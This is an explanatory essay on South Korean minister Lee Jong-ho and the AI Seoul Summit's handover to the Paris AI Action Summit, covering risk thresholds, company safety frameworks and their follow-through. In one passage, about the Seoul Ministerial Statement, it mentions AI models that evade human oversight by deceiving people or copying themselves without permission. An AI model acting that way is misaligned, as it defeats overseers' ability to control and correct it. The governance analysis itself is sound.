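# Lee Jong-ho and the handover from the AI Seoul Summit to France's AI Action Summit

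## Who is Lee Jong-ho, and why did the summits pass through Seoul?

Lee Jong-ho is a semiconductor engineer who was South Korea's Minister of Science and ICT (information and communication technology) from 10 May 2022 to 16 August 2024. He earned his master's degree and doctorate at Seoul National University, and later returned there as a professor of electrical and computer engineering and director of the Inter-University Semiconductor Research Center. His best-known invention is the bulk FinFET, which he developed in 2001 with KAIST, a Korean science and technology university. In a FinFET, the part of the transistor that carries current stands up from the chip like a fin and the gate wraps around it, so the gate can switch the current off more completely than in a flat transistor. In the bulk version, the fin rises from an ordinary silicon wafer, which keeps manufacturing costs down. A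 biography on the website of the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, credits Lee with 514 papers, 86 patents and the first technology for mass-producing FinFETs.

Lee, a transistor engineer, co-hosted a day of the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 because his ministry, MSIT, is responsible for Korea's AI policy. The summit was the second in a series of intergovernmental meetings on AI, which began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued after Seoul in Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Decisions at Bletchley led both to Seoul hosting the second summit and to Lee's role there.

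### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British government convened the first AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking site. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, took part, as did the European Union. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) puts attendance at about 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society. Attendees included OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Elon Musk, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, joined by video.

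Their subject was frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Which models count changes as the technology advances, so any rule governments write for "the frontier" covers different models each year. On the first day the countries agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a political text with no legal force. According to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), the signatories saw substantial risks in deliberate misuse of such models and in people losing control of them, and worried most about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They accepted that the harm could be "serious, even catastrophic".

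A smaller group went further on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, including South Korea and France but not China, along with the EU and ten companies. The governments agreed to build their own capacity to evaluate models, according to their circumstances, and the companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. Participants also backed a scientific report on the state of frontier AI, chaired by Bengio.

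Britain used the summit to present its AI safety institute, a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. It was the first in the world, and the United States announced another. The British institute was not a regulator and relied on companies' promises to let it examine models before release.

The remaining term, "risk threshold", means a level of capability or danger at which a model's risk counts as severe unless somebody reduces it. For instance, a developer might decide that a model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon has crossed the threshold. The developer would then have to add safeguards or hold the model back. Participants at Bletchley discussed a version of this idea but went no further. Some suggested that once a model passed certain "capability thresholds", governments should presume it dangerous until its developer had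 proved it safe.

The British chair placed that suggestion on a list of eight "more ambitious" matters for later meetings. The list also included turning voluntary commitments into law, testing models during training, requiring an off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure, and deciding how to handle open-source models. According to the UK government, participants agreed to return to these matters at the summits Korea and France would host. The two countries therefore inherited the questions that participants had found too hard at Bletchley, and the list was not divided between them.

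### Two hosts and two ways of counting

On the first morning of the AI Safety Summit, Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, said that Korea would host the next summit in six months and France would follow in a year (*Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*). The accompanying British announcement described a smaller role for Korea, which would co-host a "mini virtual summit", and said France would host the next one in person.

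Sources differ on who decided to hold a summit between Bletchley and Paris. *Paris AI Action Summit Nationalism Beats Out Multilateralism* (2025), from the consultancy DGA Group, says the British government concluded that a yearly event was too slow for the technology and worked with South Korea on a smaller one six months after Bletchley. *The AI Seoul Summit*, by Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of the Washington think tank CSIS, says the participants at Bletchley agreed to meet every six months. Both accounts give speed as the motive, but neither explains why South Korea hosted.

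Korea had been putting itself forward. It had co-hosted a summit on military AI with the Netherlands in February 2023. In *Opening Remarks*, its foreign minister, Cho (2024), recalled that President Yoon had argued in Paris in June 2023 for worldwide rules on digital ethics and AI. That September the Yoon government published a Digital Bill of Rights, a charter of principles for the digital age. A British government looking for a willing partner at short notice would have found one quickly, though this is an inference from the sequence of events.

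France's side is a little better documented. Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for the Paris summit, told the Washington AI Network (2024) podcast that France had "volunteered". She linked the offer to Bletchley and to a report on French AI policy that she had co-chaired. Macron received the report only in March 2024, four months after Donelan's announcement, so it can hardly have prompted the offer, though the work on it may have.

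None of this followed a written procedure. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2025), the AI governance researchers Velasco, Martinet and colleagues called the series "improvised" and observed that it depended heavily on each host's ability to organise a complicated event quickly. They recommended that the past, present and next hosts form a coordinating group. No such group existed in November 2023, so Korea would have to pass anything on to France through the Seoul meeting itself or ordinary diplomacy.

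MSIT published its account of Bletchley on 8 November 2023, and South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs carried it as *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance* (2023). According to this account, Korea's mini summit, which did not yet have a number, would conduct an interim review of what countries had done since Bletchley and discuss the agenda for "the second summit". Lee had briefed reporters in Seoul on 7 November, and Asia Business Daily's report of that briefing, *Korea Leads Global AI Norm Discussions... Hosts AI Safety Summit*, makes clear that the second summit was the French one.

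On this reading, preparing the French summit was part of Seoul's purpose from the start. The evidence is Korean, and the newspaper report and the ministry's notice probably draw on the same briefing material, so they are closer to one source than two. British documents are compatible with this reading but vaguer. The Chair's Summary referred the unresolved questions to both summits but did not give Korea the task of drawing up France's agenda. The UK government's later programme for Seoul, in *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024*, presented the meeting as a successor to Bletchley with its own priorities and did not mention France.

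The numbering of the summits had been unsettled from the first day. A Reuters dispatch, published in The Korea Times as *Korea, France to host next two AI Safety Summits* (2023), already described the French event as the third gathering. Korean usage soon followed. Asia Business Daily's *Minister Lee Jong-ho of the Ministry of Science and ICT Meets*, which reports on a March 2024 video conference between Lee and Donelan on Korean-British cooperation, calls the coming Seoul meeting the "2nd AI Safety Summit". When the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May 2024, they too counted Paris as the third gathering, which formally made Seoul a full member of the series rather than an interim review.

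The event also grew, from the teleconference MSIT had expected in November 2023 to a two-day summit where leaders met by video and ministers met in person. Lee and Donelan were still discussing its timing, format and programme in March 2024.

Meanwhile, the French meeting slipped past November 2024, a year after Bletchley. Reuters reported on 29 April 2024 that the French government had postponed it to 2025, in a story Daily Sabah ran as *Second global AI safety summit faces thorny questions, less crowd* (2024). In the week of the Seoul summit, Fast Company Middle East's *The global AI safety movement is already dead* gave the month as February, and the final dates were 10 and 11 February 2025.

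Reuters gave no reason for the delay, and neither did Bouverot when she discussed the date that July. The postponement came before Macron called the snap parliamentary election in June 2024, so the election doesn't explain it. Nearly nine months separated Seoul from Paris, although Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had promised a summit every six months. Lee left office in August 2024, so he could not have attended as minister even if the summit had been held in November.

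### What Lee said in November 2023

Lee spoke several times at Bletchley. The fullest press account is The Korea Times' *Korea calls for AI reliability at global summit*. In a keynote at a session on what policymakers should do to reduce AI's risks, he said, "We must secure adequate reliability and safety for AI," but added that governments should do this only within limits that do not hinder the technology's development. He presented the Digital Bill of Rights and called for an international AI organisation under the United Nations. In a closing speech about the mini summit, he said Korea would contribute responsibly to a global order for the safe use of AI.

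Much of this was government policy rather than Lee's own idea. Yoon also introduced the Digital Bill of Rights in his video address to the summit and offered Korea's support for a UN body. Lee's remark about safety within limits is better evidence of his own position. He treated safety as an obligation limited by the pace of development. He did not say what should happen if the two conflicted, for example if a model could be made safe only by delaying it for a year.

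MSIT was blunter about its priorities in its notice on the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' site. It reported that the Korean delegation had used its bilateral meetings to express a preference for minimal regulation, so as not to hold back the industry's growth. The notice attributes this preference to the delegation rather than to Lee, but he led the ministry that wrote it, and the preference is consistent with what he said in public.

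Lee's position was also well within the consensus at Bletchley, so Korea was not the dissenter at a safety meeting. The countries there agreed that governments should consider regulation friendly to innovation, and Donelan's opening speech asked policymakers for rules that "preserve innovation". Lee's more individual contribution was a plea for low-power AI chips, a subject from his own field.

Back in Seoul on 7 November, Lee told reporters that he felt "a heavy responsibility" because Korea would lead the next summit. He said his ministry would study the proposals that had come out of Bletchley, including a framework for safety testing and a Korean AI safety research institute, and would make policy after consulting the private sector thoroughly. He did not yet commit to building anything. In the British announcement of 1 November, an unnamed spokesperson for the Korean government said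 Lee was "delighted" at Korea's role.

### Who ran what in Seoul

The summit took place on 21 and 22 May 2024. Yoon and Sunak chaired the leaders' session by video on the first day. Lee and Donelan co-hosted the digital ministers' meeting in person on the second day, at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology in Seoul. Korea's foreign ministry ran a separate conference there the same day, the AI Global Forum, which Cho opened. CSIS found that the two events had mostly the same participants.

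Attendance was lower than at Bletchley. Reuters had reported in April that the Canadian and Dutch governments and the EU's chief technology regulators would not attend. An official at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Reuters that the organisation was concentrating on Paris. Canada's absence was not complete, since it appears among the governments in the leaders' text on AI safety science, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024).

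Lee's authority, then, covered one of the summit's two days, and he shared that day with a British minister. But he had helped to plan the whole event, as the March call with Donelan shows. He also announced the Seoul pledge at the foreign ministry's forum, in which Korean and foreign companies promised to develop and use AI responsibly, according to Asia Business Daily's *Commitment to Responsible AI Development*. More countries took part in his session than in the leaders' session. The hosts followed Bletchley's practice of inviting China to the ministers' meeting but not the leaders', and 27 countries and the EU signed the resulting Seoul Ministerial Statement. The summit's principal political text, however, was the Seoul Declaration, which the leaders had agreed the day before Lee's session opened.

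## What did Lee and the Seoul texts pass on to France?

Lee's first statement on continuity in 2024 came in the UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* (2024), the April release that gave the summit's dates. He said he was pleased that Korea "takes the baton from the UK", called Bletchley a milestone, and hoped that Seoul would strengthen cooperation on innovation and inclusion as well as safety. He did not mention France, although MSIT had told Koreans five months earlier that the Seoul summit would help prepare the French one.

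His next statement, on 21 May, the summit's first day, was about the AI companies. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* attributes it only to "Minister Lee", but names Lee Jong-ho as co-chair of the ministers' session. He welcomed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies had just made, and said no country or company could ensure AI safety alone. He expected the companies to apply effective safeguards at every stage from design to use. He again did not mention France, though the companies' deadline was the French summit.

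Lee spoke about the French summit on 22 May, after the ministers' session. In the UK government's closing release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI*, he promised to "carry forward the achievements" of Korea and Britain to the next summit. In a similar remark in Korean, translated in Asia Business Daily's *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors... 'Seoul Ministerial Statement' Adopted*, he said he hoped to take the results of both summits to France and create a "Seoul Effect" that would pool the world's efforts on safety, innovation and inclusion. He was probably adapting "Bletchley effect", a phrase Donelan had been using since at least April.

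Both remarks state an intention without giving details. Lee did not say which achievements he meant or who would take them to Paris.

### Two ministers, one press release

Donelan's statement in the closing release has almost nothing in common with Lee's. She said the Seoul agreements began "Phase Two of our AI Safety agenda", in which countries would take concrete steps against AI's risks. Companies would set risk thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and governments would work together to determine the point at which risks become severe. She added that Britain would continue to play the leading role.

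Lee began with safety, innovation and inclusion, the three goals of AI governance that the 27 countries and the EU had adopted. He then promised that Korea would strengthen cooperation among the world's AI safety institutes, and that it would share successful examples of low-power AI chips to limit AI's damage to energy supplies and the environment.

Lee, the Korean minister, spoke of continuity with Paris but did not mention thresholds, the most specific piece of work the governments had set themselves before that summit. Donelan, the British minister, stressed that work, though she did not mention France.

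This difference is weak evidence of disagreement, because these were short press statements that officials may well have written to complement each other. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024) lists two sessions for the ministers' day, "Action to Strengthen AI Safety" and "Approach for Sustainability and Resilience". Donelan's remarks fit the first session, and Lee's remarks on chips fit the second. Lee had also welcomed the companies' commitments the day before, which are largely about thresholds. Still, the two statements show what each minister most wanted the public to remember.

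### What was due before Paris

*The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) reprints the texts that governments agreed to in Seoul. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), a copy in an online archive of AI policy documents, contains the companies' promises. Four passages in these texts refer to the French summit.

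| Passage | Who was to act | By when | How firm the wording was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration, paragraph 9 | Nobody in particular | No deadline | Leaders "look forward to our third gathering" in France |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, W2 | The authors of the international scientific report | Before Paris | Ministers "look forward to" the final version |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, W3 | The signatory governments, with companies, civil society and academics | Before Paris | Ministers "plan to collaborate", with the "ambition" of developing proposals |
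| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies | By the Paris summit | Companies "undertake" to publish safety frameworks, under "voluntary" commitments |

None of this was legally binding. France signed both the Seoul Declaration and the Ministerial Statement, so it had accepted these expectations before hosting its own summit. But neither text gave the next host any extra duties, such as putting a particular subject on the agenda.

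Paragraph 9 secured only a third meeting in the series. In paragraph W2, ministers looked forward to the work of Bengio's panel. They could be fairly confident of seeing it, because the panel already existed and had published its interim report in time for Seoul. They could hardly have done more, since the panel was independent.

In paragraph W3, the most ambitious one, ministers planned to identify risk thresholds for frontier AI and to define the capabilities that could pose severe risks. To define a capability, governments would describe something a model might be able to do, such as help a terrorist group make a biological weapon. To set a threshold, they would also have to decide how much help is too much and how a tester could tell.

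Elsewhere in the statement, the ministers named two kinds of capability to start from. A model might give meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers kept the idea of thresholds from Bletchley but dropped the suggestion that governments should presume that any model exceeding them is dangerous.

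Press accounts made W3 sound firmer than it was. According to the UK government, countries had agreed "to develop shared risk thresholds". In W3, ministers hoped to produce proposals, and they did not call the thresholds shared. Landi (2024), in *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI*, reported that the proposals were meant for discussion at the French summit. The ministers had written only "for consideration in advance of" the summit, so France could hold it without discussing thresholds and break no promise made in Seoul. The ministers also did not name anyone to draft the proposals or set a date for a meeting to consider them.

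The 16 companies, which included Korea's Naver and Samsung Electronics, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu, accepted a firmer deadline. Each promised to publish a framework setting out the thresholds at which it would consider severe risks intolerable unless it could reduce them. The framework had to explain the thresholds with reasons and specific examples, and describe what the company would do if a model reached one. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold.

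This last promise is stricter than anything the governments wrote for themselves, but the companies control its terms. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". The commitments mention outside evaluators but don't require a company to let them decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. A company may change its approach later if it publishes its reasons, and it may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, provided the harm would outweigh the public benefit. It must also explain how outsiders take part in assessing its models, "if at all", so it could comply by reporting that they take no part. Companies face no penalty for missing the deadline. In the UK government release, Bengio welcomed the commitments but said that regulation would obviously have to accompany them.

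A further problem was that companies could not count on seeing the governments' threshold proposals before publishing their own thresholds. Governments hoped to have their proposals ready before the Paris summit, and companies had to publish by then. British officials were still adding organisations to the list of signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

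Lee's own safety promise, cooperation among AI safety institutes, had no Paris deadline. In the Seoul Statement of Intent, the leaders of ten countries and the EU expressed a "shared ambition" to develop an international network of partners in AI safety science. The larger group of ministers planned to share good practice and test data "as appropriate" and work together on guidelines for safety testing. Lee was following President Yoon, who had stressed a network of institutes at the leaders' session the day before, according to Asia Business Daily.

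### Who signed the Ministerial Statement

Some Korean reports give 28 signatory countries instead of 27 because they include the EU. Asia Business Daily has "28 Countries" in its headline, while *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* (2024), a Yonhap story carried by the Philippine News Agency, refers more precisely to 28 countries and international organisations.

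Some of the signatories seem not to have attended. Nine of them (Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Italy, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, Nigeria and New Zealand) are missing from the list of main participants that Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published. The ministers' session was also short, scheduled from 2:20 to 5:40 p.m. according to Asia Business Daily's *One Day Before the 'AI Seoul Summit'*. Officials had presumably settled most of the text before Lee and Donelan opened the meeting, which makes it harder to credit either minister with a particular clause.

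Landi reported that China attended but did not sign, though it had joined the Bletchley Declaration six months earlier. The UK government said Chinese representatives took part in that day's safety talks, including on possible areas of collaboration before Paris, and hoped China would stay involved. But the plan to work on thresholds included only the signatories, so one of the two leading AI powers had no stated part in it.

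### Lee's low-power chips

Of the items in the Seoul texts, low-power AI chips have the clearest connection to Lee. He had made AI chips a priority from his first weeks in office. Lim reported in *Minister Lee Jong-ho of the Ministry of Science and ICT* that Lee's first field visit as minister was to FuriosaAI, a Korean company that designs AI chips. Lee said there that Korea could lead the world market for them.

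Part of the reason was his own research on FinFETs, which leak less current than flat transistors and so waste less power. In January 2024 he told reporters that he had personally proposed K-Cloud, a government programme to put Korean AI chips into Korean data centres. Asia Business Daily's *Minister Lee Jong-ho of Science and Technology* quotes him saying that, as a researcher of low-power semiconductors, he thought a cloud service built on them would be competitive. He also called low-power chips essential for dealing with climate change. His ministry hoped that further K-Cloud research would let AI services run on a tenth of the power needed by the best graphics processors, the chips that run most AI.

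The other part was Korea's position in the chip industry. According to MSIT figures in Daum's *800 billion won of Korean taxpayer money going into AI chips*, Korea had 56 percent of the world market for memory chips in 2022 but only 3 percent of the market that includes AI chips. Lee's ministry planned to spend 826.2 billion won (over $600 million at the time) on AI chips by 2030. Some of the money was for "processing-in-memory" chips, which do calculations inside the memory. An ordinary computer moves data between memory and processor, which takes time and energy. Processing-in-memory chips can save both by avoiding much of this movement. Korea's strength in memory could therefore help it enter a market where it was weak, and low power consumption would be a selling point.

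Lee presented the policy differently to different audiences. When he launched K-Cloud in June 2023, he promised all possible support to help Korean AI chips enter the world market, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government Launches 'K-Cloud Project' in Full Swing*. At the international summits he spoke about electricity and carbon emissions. These motives are compatible, since the same chips served both.

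At Bletchley, several countries asked Korea, as the next host, to find additional subjects for discussion, and Lee suggested low-power chips, according to Asia Business Daily. MSIT reported in a notice on the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' site that many delegations showed interest, but a ministry is likely to report a good reception for its own minister's idea.

The idea was also national strategy by April 2024, when the Korean government set itself the goal of becoming the world leader in low-power AI chips by 2027. Asia Business Daily's *National Artificial Intelligence Committee Launches in June* described the plan, in which the government also saw a successful Seoul summit as a way to strengthen Korea's leadership in AI. On 21 May, Asia Business Daily's *Improving Power Efficiency is Key to Semiconductor Advancement* reported that low-power chips were on the agenda of the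 ministers' session. It cited the International Energy Agency's then-current estimates that a ChatGPT request used 2.9 watt-hours of electricity, compared with 0.3 for a Google search.

The result was one sentence in paragraph 2.4 of the Ministerial Statement, under the heading of innovation. In it, ministers encouraged companies to promote resource-efficient AI, giving "applying low-power AI chips" and environmentally friendly data centres as examples. The sentence sets no deadline and does not mention Korea or Paris. MSIT told reporters that the statement included South Korea's vision for low-power chips, according to the Philippine News Agency. That description is generous, but a subject Lee had raised at Bletchley was now in a text that France and 26 other countries had signed. His successor, Yoo Sang-im, raised it again in Paris, as Asia Business Daily's *At AI Summit, Korea Raises Low-Power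 Technology Issue* reported.

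## Did the turn away from safety begin in Seoul or in Paris?

In Seoul, governments added innovation and inclusivity to the summit series' agenda, but they also took on more safety work than they had at Bletchley. France then made safety one of five themes, and countries in Paris adopted a statement with no specific safety commitment. France therefore made the larger change. It is less clear whether Korea and Britain made that change easier by widening the agenda first.

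### The case for Seoul

Lee and President Yoon both presented the wider agenda as an achievement. In his welcoming remarks to the ministers on 22 May 2024, reported by Lim, Lee said the leaders had expanded the discussion the day before to include innovation and inclusion as well as safety, and that the Seoul Declaration was the result. Yoon had already told the leaders that the summit would "expand the scope of discussion to innovation and inclusivity".

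Allen and Adamson at CSIS were less sure. They thought there was "some merit" in critics' complaint that the extra topics diluted what made Bletchley unusual. The United Nations, the OECD and the G7 were already discussing AI's benefits and how to share them, while Bletchley had concentrated on the dangers of the most capable models. Each new subject made the summits more like those other forums and left less time for the dangers the forums neglected. Even in Lee's short session, ministers spent one of the two parts on sustainability and resilience.

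The declaration also let later hosts that cared mostly about innovation claim to be continuing Seoul's work. Its signatories treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals", as the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* put it, and did not rank them. France made a similar claim when its Foreign Ministry's web page, *AI Action Summit* (2025), presented Paris as building on the advances made at Bletchley and Seoul.

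### The case against

Lee promoted innovation alongside safety, not as a substitute for it. In the same remarks, he said that international concern about AI's risks had grown and promised "concrete and practical measures" to ensure safety. The ministers' plan for severe-risk thresholds was the first in any of the summit texts. The companies' commitments and the network of safety institutes were also new. The network's members would share information about models' capabilities and risks and monitor safety incidents.

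Some observers at the time paid more attention to this work than to the new themes. Buckley's (2024) summary for the British industry body techUK, *Key Outcomes of the AI Seoul Summit*, listed two results from the ministers' day: the plan for thresholds and £8.5 million in British grants for research on the risks AI poses once it is built into larger systems and infrastructure. Even Allen and Adamson, who sympathized with the critics, judged that Seoul had turned the safety institute from a British and American idea into an international one.

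Later writers mostly date the break to Paris, whether or not they welcome it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, argued in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, that Seoul had advanced Bletchley's aims and that "matters took an unexpected turn" only afterwards. Richards (2025), who welcomed the change in a piece for the US Chamber of Commerce, also classed Seoul with Bletchley as a summit about safety, as did Euronews (2025). All three were looking back from Paris, which would make almost any earlier meeting look cautious, but their agreement is still some evidence that the turn began there.

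The turn away from safety probably did not begin in Seoul. The summit series lost some focus there, but the governments dropped none of Bletchley's main lines of work and set deadlines for several.

### France plans a different summit

The French redesign began well before the Paris summit. In their analysis of Seoul, Allen and Adamson gave the next meeting's new title, the AI Action Summit, and reported that officials had told them safety would be only one of five topics. President Macron had recently described an AI "battle" over talent, infrastructure, uses, investment and governance, and Allen and Adamson guessed that safety might become a subsection of governance. French officials must therefore have been planning a different kind of summit at about the time Lee was promising to carry Seoul's achievements to them. They are unlikely to have taken the idea from Seoul's three goals, though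 the goals gave them a useful precedent.

Bouverot, Macron's envoy, gave two reasons for the name "AI Action Summit". *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025) quotes her saying that a focus on safety tends to dwell on risks and keep people from "being on the front foot". She also said that after two summits the organisers wanted to show "you're not just meeting to meet". In July 2024 she had already asked for action that went beyond "commitments", according to *Anne Bouverot, President Macron’s Special Envoy for AI, calls for action* (Haddad, 2024).

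The second reason is fair criticism of a series that had produced mostly declarations. But one obvious action for France after Seoul was to check whether the companies had kept their promises. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet write in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* that the official programme left this out.

The five themes were public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety came under trust. The organisers' strongest argument for the change was wider participation. According to their *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, they involved more than 700 stakeholders in working groups and consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations. They reported that people across the world had told them they did not want to be "passive consumers" of AI. They also promised a shift "from science fiction to reality".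 Campos and Touzet saw a blunter version on banners in the main hall, "AI Science, not Science Fiction".

### What the countries signed

The Paris summit's main text was the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists 58 countries, including South Korea, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. Some other counts are slightly higher. China signed, although it had not signed the Ministerial Statement in Seoul.

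The signatories set six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation without market concentration, good effects on work, sustainability, and international governance. They announced a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs, and an observatory on its energy use with the International Energy Agency. On safety, they commended Bletchley and Seoul for advancing cooperation and said "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". In diplomatic language, noting a commitment means acknowledging it without renewing it. The text does not mention risk thresholds, the institute network or the international scientific report.

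France gave Seoul little credit even where the two agendas matched. Ministers had already taken up AI's energy use in Lee's session, but the Paris signatories said they had discussed AI and energy "at a Summit for the first time".

The United States and Britain both refused to sign the declaration, apparently for opposite reasons. The British government told the BBC that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. The British minister Twycross (2025) repeated this almost word for word in a letter that July. The prime minister's office denied following the United States, and Britain did sign agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*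 that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with.

The American government declined to give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette. In CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*, Laura Caroli cites reports that the US disliked the text's emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in the Times that the US had demanded a text that did not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The final version refers to the UN and sustainability but not to existential risk. American pressure may have changed little, since Ó hÉigeartaigh also says that the organisers' leaked draft, which was circulating before the Times report, barely alluded to Bletchley's aims.

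### The argument in Paris

Macron opened by announcing €109 billion of investment in AI in France. He promised to build data centres as fast as Notre-Dame was restored, a project that special rules had helped speed up. "We will simplify," he said, according to the Gulf Times, adding that Europe had to "resynchronise with the rest of the world". In his closing speech the next day, he still favoured cutting red tape, but Hallam (2025) reports in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* that he also defended regulation as a way to keep the public's trust. "We need a trustworthy AI," he said.

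The US vice president, JD Vance, said, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," as Shivaram (2025) reported for American public radio in *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's*. He had come to talk about opportunity, and he warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech for rejecting a precautionary approach.

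The safety researchers mainly complained about timing. Bengio told Axios (*"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*, 2025) that the science pointed to major risks soon enough that leaders should take them much more seriously, and that the summit had "missed this opportunity". Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, used nearly the same words in a company statement. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risk, urged countries not to sign.

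According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, the organisers cut safety from the agenda rather than just moving it down. They put discussion of the scientific report in a back room, and participants who wanted to present company frameworks or new security threats had to hire hotels around Paris. That description seems accurate for the leaders' meeting but a little strong for the week as a whole, since Caroli found that safety was still actively discussed at the side events.

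Defenders of the broader agenda also had a serious case. Bletchley had brought together 28 countries, while participants in Paris came from more than 100, many of which will use AI without building the most advanced models. In a speech published by the UN, Secretary-General António Guterres warned against a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots". Müller and Spielkamp run AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of automated systems. Their *AI Action Summit in Paris* credited the summit with making AI's own sustainability a subject of international politics. Torchio's *The Paris Summit* (2025) called Macron's broader ambitions "commendable" but counted the lack of safety commitments as a failure.

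Torchio's position seems right. The governments could have discussed jobs or electricity without ignoring work that was already due. Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the critics, also points out that other international bodies were already dealing with the wider questions. If leaders stopped discussing catastrophic risk at these summits, they had no comparable meeting where they could discuss it.

### What became of the tasks set in Seoul

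The figures for companies below come mainly from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

| Task set in Seoul | Position at the Paris summit | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Final scientific report | Published in late January 2025 | A second edition came out before the New Delhi summit |
| Governments' proposals on risk thresholds | None in the Paris statement | EU guidance and a California law leave companies to define thresholds |
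| Safety frameworks from 16 companies | Due on 10 February 2025; six companies had fallen short | Ten of the 16 had published by March 2025, and still ten in December |
| Network of safety institutes | In existence, with the US in the chair | Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute days after the summit |

Bengio's panel, which did not depend on the host, completed all of its work. The institute network was also making progress. France announced INESIA, its equivalent of a safety institute, a week before the summit. China also announced a body, though Caroli notes that it works differently from the British and American institutes.

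The governments did worst on the task that was most clearly theirs, working out thresholds together as they had planned in Seoul. By December 2025, according to METR, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asked companies to define tiers of risk, and California's Senate Bill 53 required large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds. These rules are firmer than anything the companies accepted in Seoul, and the California one is law, but both still let each company set its own thresholds.

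The companies' record looks weaker in detail than in the overall counts. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, cites a tracker that found six companies fully compliant after the deadline, four partly compliant and six short of their promises. The Midas Project (2025), the watchdog group that made the tracker, gave no company more than a B- and called the published thresholds vague. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Mistral, Zhipu, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute as having published no framework. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

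Publishing a policy was also only part of what the companies had promised. According to METR's comparison of the policies, eight of the original 16 companies set capability thresholds. Korea's Naver and Canada's Cohere published policies without them. Only six of the 16 set conditions for halting development of a model, although all had promised in Seoul to stop if safeguards were not enough.

Mistral, France's leading AI company, is the most awkward case for France as host because it signed the Seoul commitments and then missed a deadline that fell at its own government's summit. More than a year later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Mistral last among the companies assessed. The three companies with failing grades were Mistral and xAI, which had made the Seoul commitments, and China's DeepSeek, which had not.

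### Why France changed course

French industrial policy is the best-supported explanation for the turn away from safety, partly because it came first. During the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy had tried to loosen the rules, and Neuillé records the argument that the Act could be lethal for Mistral. A government that saw safety rules as a threat to its main AI company had good reason to host a summit less focused on safety. France also wanted investors, and a meeting about catastrophe was unlikely to attract them.

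Competition for investment was much fiercer by February 2025. Campos and Touzet list OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project and $137 billion from the Bank of China. In January, DeepSeek had released a model that wiped about 17 percent off the share price of the chip company Nvidia. At the summit, the European Commission added €50 billion to the €150 billion that European companies and investors had pledged. This competition helps explain why the leaders talked so much about money, though not the summit's title, which France had chosen the previous year.

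The change of government in Washington came too late to have caused the redesign. Bouverot was using the new name more than three months before Donald Trump won the November 2024 election. Trump's return did change what was possible in Paris. He had cancelled Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety, and he sent a vice president who would not discuss the subject. France was not pushing for strong language on severe risks, but if it had, it would have struggled to get the United States to sign.

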